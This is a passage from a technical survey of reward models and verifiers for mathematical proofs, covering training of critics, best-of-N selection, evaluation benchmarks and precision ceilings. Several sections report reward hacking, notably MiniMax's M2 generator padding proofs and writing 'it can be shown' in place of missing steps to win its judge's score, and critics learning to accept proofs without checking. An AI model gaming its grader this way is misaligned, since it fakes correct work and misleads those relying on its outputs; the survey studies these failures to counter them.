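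The researchers started from competition problems with reference proofs, which are all correct. To get wrong proofs as well, they had four language models write new proofs in several ways. A model might reword the reference proof, write its own from scratch, or fill in key steps that the researchers had removed from the reference. The share of wrong proofs varies widely between these methods. Among the proofs in the final set that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, 19% of the reworded proofs are wrong, compared with 34% of those written from scratch and 63% of those with filled-in steps. The filled-in proofs are especially useful because their errors are local and hard to notice. The researchers also added 1,489 obviously bad proofs, such as refusals and empty answers.

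Three language models then judged each proof, five times in total, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. This filter probably removes many of the hardest cases, and it can't catch mistakes that all the judges make. To limit such mistakes, people checked a sample from each combination of problem source, writing method and generator. The researchers discarded all of a combination's proofs if the models' verdicts matched the human ones less than 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the next or 90% in the last. They accepted 18 of 30 combinations, with an average agreement of 94.3%.

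During reinforcement learning, the reward model writes a critique and a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. Since a random verdict is right about half the time, a nonsensical critique can earn a reward, and training can reinforce the nonsense until the model breaks down. The researchers therefore had a separate language model check critiques for repetition and abrupt conclusions, and gave no reward to those that had them.

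Another problem was that, early in training, critiques that accepted a proof were much shorter than those that explained an error. If every critique has the same total weight in training, each token of a short acceptance counts heavily, and the model learns to accept proofs without much checking. If every token has the same weight, long critiques dominate and the model becomes wordy. The researchers combined the two rules, giving the first a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. With one critique of 100 tokens and another of 900, the longer gets 50% of the total weight under the first rule, 90% under the second and 66% under the combination.

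The trained 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged 82.4% of 238 proofs graded by people, compared with 72.5% before training and 74.6% for a prompted GPT-5-mini. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 76.8%. Its accuracy on the wrong proofs alone was much lower. The paper's breakdown by type of error implies that it rejected about 57% of them, up from 44% before training, so its false-positive rate (the share of wrong proofs it accepts) was still about 43%.

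### DeepSeekMath-V2 and invented errors

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, relied on experts for their first labels. The experts scored proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. For a predicted score s′ and an expert score s, the reward model earned

R = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A reward model that gives a flawed proof the right score earns this reward in full even if the error it describes doesn't exist. To address this, the DeepSeek team added a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the critique and rates whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. They multiplied the original reward by this rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the training reward, this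 increase may overstate the improvement in the critiques.

Checking whether a reported error is real is easier than finding one, and the team used this to replace the experts. The reward model wrote many critiques of each new proof, and the team ran several meta-verifications on every reported error and took a vote of the results. If the vote confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the vote confirmed no errors in any critique, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this automatic procedure produced all the labels.

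Repeated checking also guides the search for a proof. The system writes 64 proofs of a problem and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques in the first round. It rewrites the best proofs using their critiques, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. If a single check notices a subtle flaw 10% of the time, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is about 0.1%. A flaw the model cannot recognise would still pass every time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same procedure with 128 proofs, which doubles the number of critiques in the first round.

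DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) also solved five of the six IMO problems, without a specially trained reward model, by prompting existing models to write, check and revise proofs.

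Training still produced a better checker in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), where a trained 35-billion-parameter model accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate critiques. The model's F1 score, a combined measure of the two kinds of mistake, was 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. This score reflects both the training and the repeated checking.

### MaxProof

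*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company MiniMax in which one model, M3, writes, criticises, repairs and chooses between proofs. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, above the human gold-medal threshold on both.

The design responds to a failure with an earlier model, M2, which MiniMax describes in its blog post *MaxProof*. The M2 generator learned to write proofs that its single judge scored highly. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and it used phrases such as "it can be shown" in place of missing steps. The share of proofs that scored well with the judge but badly with an independent scorer rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

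MiniMax therefore prioritized a low false-positive rate over average accuracy for M3. Accepting a wrong proof can reinforce a flaw in the generator's proofs, whereas rejecting a correct one only loses one reward. Simple rules first give a zero to malformed or excessively long proofs. A language model then rewrites the rest in a uniform format to reduce the influence of style on the score. Three differently configured judges, drawn from two outside models, score the result, some with a marking scheme and some without. The lowest score becomes the reward. If each judge independently accepted 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, all three would accept 73% of the correct proofs and only 0.1% of the wrong ones. Real judges share some weaknesses, so the actual reduction in false positives is smaller.

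MiniMax used the results to train M3's own critic. The critic must list the errors in a proof before choosing one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". Its reward is

R = 0.7 · R_error + 0.3 · R_verdict,

where R_error measures how well the listed errors match those that the outside judges found. A critic that guesses the verdict from a proof's style can earn at most 30% of the reward.

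MiniMax also used the flawed proofs and critiques from this training to teach the model to repair proofs. Given a problem, a flawed proof and its critique, the model wrote several corrected versions. MiniMax kept those that the judges rated correct or nearly correct, and trained the model further on them.

To solve a new problem, the system typically goes through four stages:

1. Write 32 proofs and check each one four times.
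2. Choose four promising proofs and write two new versions of each. One repairs the existing argument and the other starts again from a different direction.
3. Check the new versions and repeat for up to ten rounds. Stop early once at least two proofs have passed all their checks, since a single perfect score could be a mistake.
4. Hold a knockout tournament among the perfect proofs, or among the top four if the search ended without an early stop. The model compares two proofs at a time, and the winner is the one that gets at least two of three votes.

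With these settings the system writes at most 112 proofs and runs at most 448 checks in total, far fewer than DeepSeekMath-V2 runs in its first round. Several proofs may have the same score by the end, but the tournament can still separate them by comparing them directly. However, MiniMax reports cases in which the pool contained a better proof than the one the system chose.

Kwok and colleagues use a different tournament, which doesn't eliminate a candidate after one loss. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first and once in second position, which cancels any preference for one position. They then compare every candidate with the few leaders. For 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, against 190 for comparing every pair.

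### Agreement between AI and human graders

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared prompted models with human experts on Olympiad proofs. Each model received the problem, a reference solution and the proof, and a proof passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7. On 200 proofs, the better models agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 84% to 88% of the time. Failing every proof would give 71.5% agreement, since most of the proofs were wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for a judge that always gives the same verdict, was about 0.65 to 0.72 for these models.

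Price made little difference. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 but cost $0.0016 per proof, compared with $0.162. This weakens the case for training a small dedicated judge to save money, at least when a reference solution is available. Without one, cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the most capable models in a study by Naik and colleagues, cited by Grayzel.

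Grayzel also ran a combination of three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark. The rates in the table were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three models accept | 91% | 16% | 26% |
| All three accept | 78% | 7% | 15% |

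Even under the stricter rule, about one in seven accepted proofs is wrong. That share also depends on the fraction of all proofs that are correct, which is about a third in this benchmark. If only 5% were correct, more than 60% of the accepted proofs would be wrong at the same acceptance rates.

AI graders can be much too generous with university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded over 1,300 proofs that five AI models wrote for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Seven AI judges graded the same proofs with marking schemes that the experts had refined. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean scores from Claude Opus 4.5 were up to 0.18 higher than the experts', and those from Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 higher. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Such inflation would harm a ranking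 if it were larger for wrong proofs, but not if it were the same for every proof.

Research-level proofs are even harder to grade. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) tests a structured grading procedure for AI judges. For proofs in ordinary language, the procedure cut false positives by a factor of up to 2.5, but the judges also rejected more correct proofs, and their overall agreement with people did not improve. For proofs that rely on computer algebra or Lean code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%.

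A checker such as Lean settles whether a formal proof is correct. Learned scores are still needed for proofs in ordinary language, and they can help rank unfinished formal attempts, which the checker rejects. But *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which contains 250 pairs of formal proofs, shows that current reward models are unreliable on formal proofs too, and that general skill at judging transfers to this task better than specialised training in formal proving.

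Lean can also provide labels for proofs in prose. In the test set of *LeanPRM* (2026), a written proof is labelled correct if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones. Lean guarantees that the formal proof is valid, but the label also depends on the reviewing model comparing the two versions correctly.

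## Testing whether a model ranks solutions correctly

Developers need to know how often a reward model will rank a correct solution first, but different tests can give very different answers. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, scored the correct solution higher in 98.7% of the pairs in one test but ranked it first on only 20.5% of the problems in another, according to figures in *AceMath*, although both tests take their problems from MATH-500. The results differ partly because the tests count successes differently and partly because they contain different solutions.

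### Pairwise accuracy and AUC

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs, each made of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, in which the model scores the right one higher. A model with 90% pairwise accuracy can still often choose a wrong solution in best-of-N selection. If one candidate is right and nine are wrong, the right one must outscore all nine. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%.

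The true figure depends on how the errors are spread across problems. In 100 such problems there are 900 comparisons, and a model with 90% accuracy gets 90 of them wrong. If it gets all nine comparisons wrong on ten problems, the right candidate still comes first on the other 90 problems. If it gets one comparison wrong on each of 90 problems, the right candidate comes first on only ten.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on right solutions mixed with wrong ones from randomly chosen language models. The model scored the right solution highest 88.9% of the time against one wrong solution, 74.4% against three and 59.4% against nine. If its errors were independent, it would have scored the right solution highest 70% of the time against three and 35% against nine. Its errors evidently cluster on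 some problems, but its accuracy still falls by almost 30 points between one wrong solution and nine.

If a problem has several right candidates, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). To draw this curve, they lower an acceptance threshold step by step and plot the true-positive rate, the share of right candidates accepted, against the false-positive rate, the share of wrong ones accepted. In the earlier ranking-loss example, the right candidates score 2.0 and 0.5 and the wrong ones 1.0, 0.0, −1.0 and −2.0. A threshold just below 2.0 accepts half of the right candidates and none of the wrong ones. Lowering it past 1.0 accepts a quarter of the wrong ones, and lowering it past 0.5 accepts the other right one. The area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875. This equals the pairwise accuracy, since the right candidate scores higher in seven of the eight right-wrong pairs. In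 general, AUC is the probability that a random right candidate outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half.

Like the ranking loss, AUC measures the whole ranking and not just the top candidate. If a wrong candidate ranks first among the eight cosine candidates and the three right ones come next, the right candidates rank above the wrong ones in 12 of the 15 right-wrong pairs. AUC is then 0.80, but the system returns the wrong answer, 28. If one right candidate ranks first and the other two rank last, AUC is only 0.33, but the system returns the right answer, 152.

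### Why scores from different problems don't mix

AUC can be badly misleading when candidates from different problems are pooled. Suppose that nine of ten candidates are right on an easy problem and one of ten is right on a hard problem. A reward model that scores candidates only by the problem's difficulty gives 0.9 to every candidate for the easy problem and 0.1 to every candidate for the hard one. All the scores within each problem tie, so AUC is 0.5 and choosing a solution by its score is no better than choosing at random. Pooling the 20 candidates raises AUC to 0.90, mainly because 81 of the 100 pairs compare a right solution to the easy problem with a wrong solution to the hard one.

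Pooling can also hide a good ranking. If the right and wrong candidates score 2 and 1 on one problem and −3 and −4 on another, the ranking within each problem is perfect, but the pooled AUC is 0.75. This can happen with reward models such as Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, whose scores aren't comparable across problems. For selection, the useful figure is the average per-problem AUC over problems that have both right and wrong candidates.

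### Best-of-N accuracy and calibration

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems on which the top-scoring candidate is correct. It measures the selection task directly, but it is hard to interpret without the accuracy of majority voting and the coverage, which is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. Suppose a reward model chooses correctly on seven of ten problems, majority voting is correct on six, and nine problems have at least one correct candidate. The reward model's best-of-N accuracy is 70%. It gets one more problem right than majority voting does, while a perfect selector would get three more.

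A reward model is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the solutions that score 0.8 are correct. Researchers check this by grouping solutions with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct solutions. They also use the Brier score, the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower Brier score is better.

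A model can be calibrated without ranking well. If it gives all eight cosine candidates a score of 0.375, the scores match the true share of right answers, three in eight, and the Brier score is 0.23, but equal scores don't separate right candidates from wrong ones. A model that gives the right candidates 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.8 ranks them perfectly, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.40.

A developer needs calibrated scores to decide whether the best candidate is good enough to return, or whether to stop generating early. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small reward model that uses the generator's hidden states for all the candidates together to predict the probability that each is right. It was better calibrated than strong alternatives, and its best-of-64 accuracy was up to 6% higher in relative terms. A version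 that stops all generation once one score passes a threshold matched the alternatives' accuracy in less than half the time. The better calibration may not have caused the better selection, since information about the other candidates could help with both. The researchers also checked calibration on the selected answers alone, which is a stricter check because the highest of 64 scores is more likely than most to be an overestimate.

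### The Qwen team's best-of-8 results

Zhang and colleagues compared a dozen reward models on the same candidates, eight per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The best was their own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

| Test set | Majority vote | Best reward model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| MATH | 87.1% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| Minerva Math | 41.2% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| GaoKao 2023 (English) | 72.5% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
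| OlympiadBench | 44.4% | 48.1% | 59.6% |
| College Math | 47.8% | 49.3% | 52.6% |
| MMLU STEM | 73.8% | 81.1% | 90.5% |
| Average | 66.2% | 69.3% | 74.7% |

On average, the reward model closed 3.1 points, or about 36%, of the 8.5-point gap between the vote and coverage. More than half of that gain came from Minerva Math and MMLU STEM. On OlympiadBench, it closed only 3.7 points of a 15.2-point gap.

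Most other process reward models of the time did worse than the vote. The seven from other groups averaged between 61.6% and 64.9%, and each scored at least three points below the vote on MMLU STEM. A developer who used one of them would have needed more computation and gotten less accurate answers.

The result also depends on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat the vote on all seven sets when the candidates came from the 7-billion-parameter generator. With candidates from the 72-billion-parameter version, it averaged 69.9%, below the vote's 70.2%. Skywork-PRM-7B, one of the seven models from other groups, was 1.4 points below the vote in the Qwen team's test but 1.3 points above it in *AceMath*'s test, which mixes candidates from eight generators. The best reward model in *AceMath*'s test, AceMath-72B-RM, closed 37% of the gap between the vote and coverage.

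A small test set can change which model appears best. In a second comparison, with 64 candidates per problem and six test sets, the outcome model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B averaged 60.5% and the process model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 59.2%. One of the sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. The outcome model chose correctly on 11 and the process model on seven. Without AIME, the process model averages 66.3% and the outcome model 65.3%.

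### When finding errors does not improve selection

ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection can rank the same reward models in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues tested all five models in the table. The first three have 7 billion parameters and differ in the source of their step labels.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 65.9% | 40.1 |
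| Judge model's labels | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (outcome model) | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process model) | 69.3% | 78.3 |

The model with Monte Carlo labels was the best of the first three at selection and the worst at finding errors. But its lead in selection is only one point, and it shrinks to 0.4 points without Minerva Math. Another model, trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, did worse than all three on both tests. The evidence that Monte Carlo labels improve selection is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that a large improvement in finding errors can leave selection almost unchanged. The two 72-billion-parameter models show this too, as they differ by 39.4 points on ProcessBench but only 0.4 points in selection.

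One cause is that best-of-N tests give full credit for right answers reached through flawed steps, so a model that misses the flaws can score higher than one that catches them. If all the cosine candidates that end at 152 applied the false identity twice, a perfect step checker would give them low scores, like the candidates that end at 28, and might choose either answer. In ProcessBench, right-answer solutions with flawed steps are more common on harder problems, and Zheng and colleagues found no generator with a notably higher rate. Zhang and colleagues had people check right-answer solutions from their best-of-8 generator and also found more flawed ones on harder problems.

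*DuaShepherd* (2025) provides some direct evidence of this effect. It compares scores for step correctness with scores for the chance of reaching the right answer. When a model trained on PRM800K's human labels chose among solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, many of its wrong choices had scores of almost zero for the chance of reaching the right answer. According to the paper, a correctness model has trouble picking the most promising candidate when all of them contain errors. Some of the right solutions also had low correctness scores, as one would expect if they reached the answer through a flawed step.

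Most reward models of the time overlooked such flaws. Zhang and colleagues took the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a flawed step, and measured how often each model identified the error. Averaged over the four problem sets, the seven process models from other groups succeeded 9.7% to 27.8% of the time. A model that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K reached 38.2%, and only the team's two released models passed 50%, with 53.9% and 58.1%. These averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If every solution counts equally, Skywork-PRM-7B's rate falls from 27.8% to about 17%, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's rises to about 66%.

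Some process models also seem to judge mainly the final answer. When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, it depends heavily on the lowest one. For four of the models from other groups, the lowest score fell on the last step in over 40% of solutions, compared with the 17% expected by chance in a six-step solution. This happened much less often with the Qwen team's released models. The team attributes the problem to developers optimising for best-of-N results alone, but Monte Carlo labels may also contribute. These labels always mark the last step of a wrong solution as wrong, since nothing is left to complete, but they can miss errors in earlier steps.

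Unlike ranking, ProcessBench also requires a score threshold to separate right steps from wrong ones. To test the outcome model, Zhang and colleagues cut each solution off after every step and scored each partial solution. The model rejected about half of the correct solutions. Its training never fixed the level of its scores, so one threshold may not suit every problem. Its ProcessBench result may therefore understate how well it can tell good steps from bad.

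Converting verdicts into scores can also lose information. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 on ProcessBench when prompted to find errors. But when the Qwen team chose the candidate for which the model accepted the largest share of steps, best-of-8 accuracy was 65.3%, lower than the vote's accuracy. Several candidates probably tied at 100%. When the model instead compared the candidates in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 67.6%.

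### RewardMATH

The pairs on which ArmoRM scored 98.7% come from RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. Each mathematical pair in RewardBench has a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by a version of GPT-4 that was not trained on human preferences. People tend to skip steps that a language model writes out. In the 2025 study by Kim, Kang and colleagues, the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones averaged 407. A reward model can therefore score well by preferring short solutions, without checking any mathematics.

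Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) built RewardMATH to avoid this, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that RewardMATH has 483 problems, each with one right and nine wrong solutions. According to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), the right solution is a human one that GPT-4 has rewritten in a machine's style, and the wrong ones come from 14 models, both open and closed. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the right solution above all nine others. *AceMath* gives results for both tests.

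| Reward model | RewardBench pairs | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 94.4% | 17.2% |
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.5% | 26.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

The two figures for a model aren't directly comparable, because beating nine solutions is harder than beating one. The 2025 study shows the effects of the new texts and the extra wrong solutions separately. ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 67.5% when it still compared two solutions, but GPT-4o had rewritten the right one and a randomly chosen model had written the wrong one. So nearly a third of its pairwise accuracy had depended on the particular texts in RewardBench. Going from one wrong solution to nine reduced its accuracy further, to 20.5%.

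Another model, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, chose the right solution in 95.1% of the original pairs, but in only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the right solutions, although the wrong ones were unchanged. The process model ReasonEval-7B's accuracy rose from 14.8% to 38.8%. RewardBench had therefore overrated the first model and underrated the second.

RewardMATH also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit. If the correct solution comes first on one problem, second on another and fifth on a third, the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/5) / 3 = 0.57. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that prompted language models often did badly because they gave all ten solutions the same score, and a tie for first place counts as a failure.

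Some papers use the same problems differently. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* picks one of the nine wrong solutions at random, so guessing gives 50% and its results should be compared with pairwise accuracies. All of RewardMATH's right solutions went through GPT-4, while the wrong ones have many sources, so a reward model that favours GPT-4's style could still score higher for that reason.

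### Which tests predict selection from large pools

Kim, Kang and colleagues looked in 2025 for a cheap test that predicts how a reward model behaves when it chooses from very many candidates. They measured that behaviour for 14 reward models, each of which scored 1,024 candidates for every MATH-500 problem, more than 500,000 solutions per generator. For pools of n candidates, they plotted the quality of the chosen solutions against

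x = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

which measures how far the selection shifts the output away from the generator's usual solutions. It is 0 for a single candidate and about 2.4 for 1,024. They fitted one curve, f, for a reference scorer and another, g, for the reward model, and calculated

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx.

A γ of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the reference. With the answer key as the reference and candidates from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B had the lowest γ, 0.42, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had 0.46. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b had 0.99, so selecting by its scores gained almost nothing, although it had scored 95.1% on the RewardBench pairs.

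The researchers then compared γ with the results of 16 test designs. The table gives r² for seven of the designs. This is the share of the variation in γ between reward models that a straight-line fit to the test results explains.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 (RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
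| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One in three styles | One in three styles (RM-Bench) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The variety of the wrong solutions seems to matter more than their number. A test with a single wrong solution from a random model predicts γ far better than a test with three restyled copies of one wrong solution. The RM-Bench design, which averages over all nine pairings of three right and three wrong versions, predicts γ only moderately well. The gains of GRAM-R² and WorldPM on RM-Bench are therefore weaker evidence about selection from large pools than their size suggests.

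The highest correlations probably overstate slightly how well the designs work, because the tests and the measurement of γ use the same MATH-500 problems. With 14 reward models, a difference of a few hundredths means nothing. The study also used only two generators, both weak by later standards. But γ tracked best-of-64 accuracy closely on a separate set of Chinese college entrance problems too, and the gap between 0.03 and 0.94 is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

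The best test for selection isn't necessarily the best for reinforcement learning. With three right and three wrong solutions, a strict count that requires every right solution to outscore every wrong one predicted γ slightly better than average pairwise accuracy did (0.94 against 0.89). But strict counts were worse at predicting how good a generator became after training with the reward model. The researchers suggest that training depends more on a steady signal across all solutions than on an exact order. They warn against designing a test only to maximise its correlation with γ.

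### What a sound test contains

The most direct test for a developer who wants to use a reward model to choose answers is best-of-N selection with the same generator, kind of problems and N as in actual use. The problems must be new to both the reward model and its base model. The test results should include majority-vote accuracy and coverage on the same candidates, since a selection accuracy of 70% is poor if majority voting reaches 72% but excellent if coverage is 71%. If the generator may change, the test must include candidates from several generators.

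The test also needs enough problems. With an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about two points for 500 problems and over eight for 30. Comparing two reward models on identical candidates is more precise, because only the problems on which they differ affect the result. If only the first model is right on 30 of 500 problems and only the second is right on another 20, the difference is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, so it could easily be chance. *AceMath* draws eight candidates from a pool of 64 for each problem, repeats this 100 times and averages the results. This reduces the variation from drawing candidates, but not the uncertainty from using few problems.

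If full best-of-N tests take too much compute, a fixed set like RewardMATH is a reasonable substitute, preferably one whose correct and incorrect solutions come from many models and are similar in length. Adding reworded copies of the solutions can expose a reward model that relies on phrasing. In *rewordbench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that minor changes to the input sharply reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance.

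When the reasoning matters as well as the answer, the developer also needs a step-level test such as ProcessBench, or people to read a sample of the solutions the reward model chose. If they read 100 solutions and find flawed steps in 20, the share of all the chosen solutions that have flawed steps is probably between 12% and 28%.

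## Why more candidates can make selection worse

Adding candidates can only raise coverage, the chance that the pool contains a correct solution. It does not always raise the chance that the reward model selects a correct solution, because a new candidate may be wrong and still score highly. If the reward model only accepts or rejects candidates, the success rate levels off, often far below coverage. If the system returns the top-scoring candidate, the success rate can rise to a peak and then fall below the accuracy of a single attempt.

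### The precision ceiling

The simplest case is a reward model that accepts or rejects each candidate, in a system that returns one of the accepted candidates at random. For a given problem, let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

a = p · t is the chance that a candidate is correct and accepted, and

s = p · t + (1 − p) · f is the chance that it is accepted at all.

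The reward model rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates is the same as shuffling the pool and taking the first accepted one. Wherever that candidate comes in the order, it is correct with probability a/s. Therefore

success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a version for several generators, and calls a/s the precision ceiling. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays the same. Extra candidates make the reward model more likely to accept at least one, but an accepted candidate is no more likely to be correct.

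The table uses a true-positive rate of 0.9 throughout.

| Share of candidates that are correct | False-positive rate | Precision ceiling | Success, N = 10 | Success, N = 100 | Coverage, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 50% | 43% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 8% | 6% | 8% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 48% | 8% | 41% | 63% |

The same reward model has a ceiling of 50% on the first problem and 8.3% on the second. On the harder problem, 99 of every 100 candidates are wrong, and the model accepts a tenth of these, which far outnumber the correct ones. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.01 would raise the ceiling to 48%, while accepting every correct candidate at the original false-positive rate would raise it only to 9.2%.

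A stricter reward model needs more candidates. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system that samples until the first acceptance draws 1/s candidates on average, which is about 9 and 53 in the last two rows of the table. The ceiling exceeds the accuracy of a single attempt by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, so if the reward model accepts right and wrong candidates equally often, drawing more candidates does not improve accuracy.

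The formula counts it as a failure when the reward model rejects every candidate. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* derives a version in which the system returns one of the rejected candidates instead. In the first row of the table, this version raises the success rate with one candidate from 9% to 10% and makes almost no difference by N = 20.

False positives do limited harm in small pools. Iyengar proves that they lower success by at most N · f, compared with a reward model that has the same true-positive rate and never accepts a wrong solution. With N = 8 candidates and a false-positive rate of f = 0.01, the loss is at most 8 percentage points. A reward model can therefore perform much better in a best-of-8 test than it would with hundreds of candidates.

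The false-positive rate also depends on the generator. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama 3.1 generators, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger generator more often. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator to accept 90% of its correct answers. A developer who changes the generator therefore needs to measure the error rates again.

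### When a wrong answer costs something

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that the ceiling can also prevent a weak generator from catching up with a strong one, however many attempts it makes. This happens when a single attempt by the strong generator is more likely to be correct than an accepted solution from the weak one. They tested this on programming tasks, using a limited set of unit tests to accept or reject programs and a more thorough set to check whether the programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker generators were wrong more often, and some of these generators could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

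Under the formula, success never declines as N grows, but the value of the answers can decline if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a benefit of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even if computing was assumed to be free.

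The cause is the mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.01, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for returning nothing. The average reward is 0.31 with one candidate, 0.36 with two and 0.19 with ten, and it approaches 0.06 as N grows. With two candidates, the reward model has already accepted a solution on 93% of the easy problems. Further candidates mostly add acceptances on the hard problems, where 11 of every 12 accepted solutions are wrong.

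The experiments used code, and their unit tests rejected no correct programs. But the ceiling applies to any check that sometimes accepts wrong solutions, including a mathematical reward model.

### Only the top of the score range matters

The accuracy of best-of-N selection depends on how often the solutions with the very highest scores are correct. This rate can differ greatly from the rate among all solutions with good scores.

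Suppose that 10% of candidates are correct, 2% of the wrong ones outscore every correct one, and the rest of the wrong ones score below every correct one. A correct candidate then outscores a wrong one 98% of the time, so the AUC is 0.98, which most developers would consider excellent.

The overrated wrong solutions make up 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of all candidates. The system succeeds if the pool contains none of them and at least one correct solution. The chance that it contains none is 0.982^N. The chance that it contains neither an overrated solution nor a correct one is 0.882^N. Subtracting gives

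success = 0.982^N − 0.882^N.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 16% |

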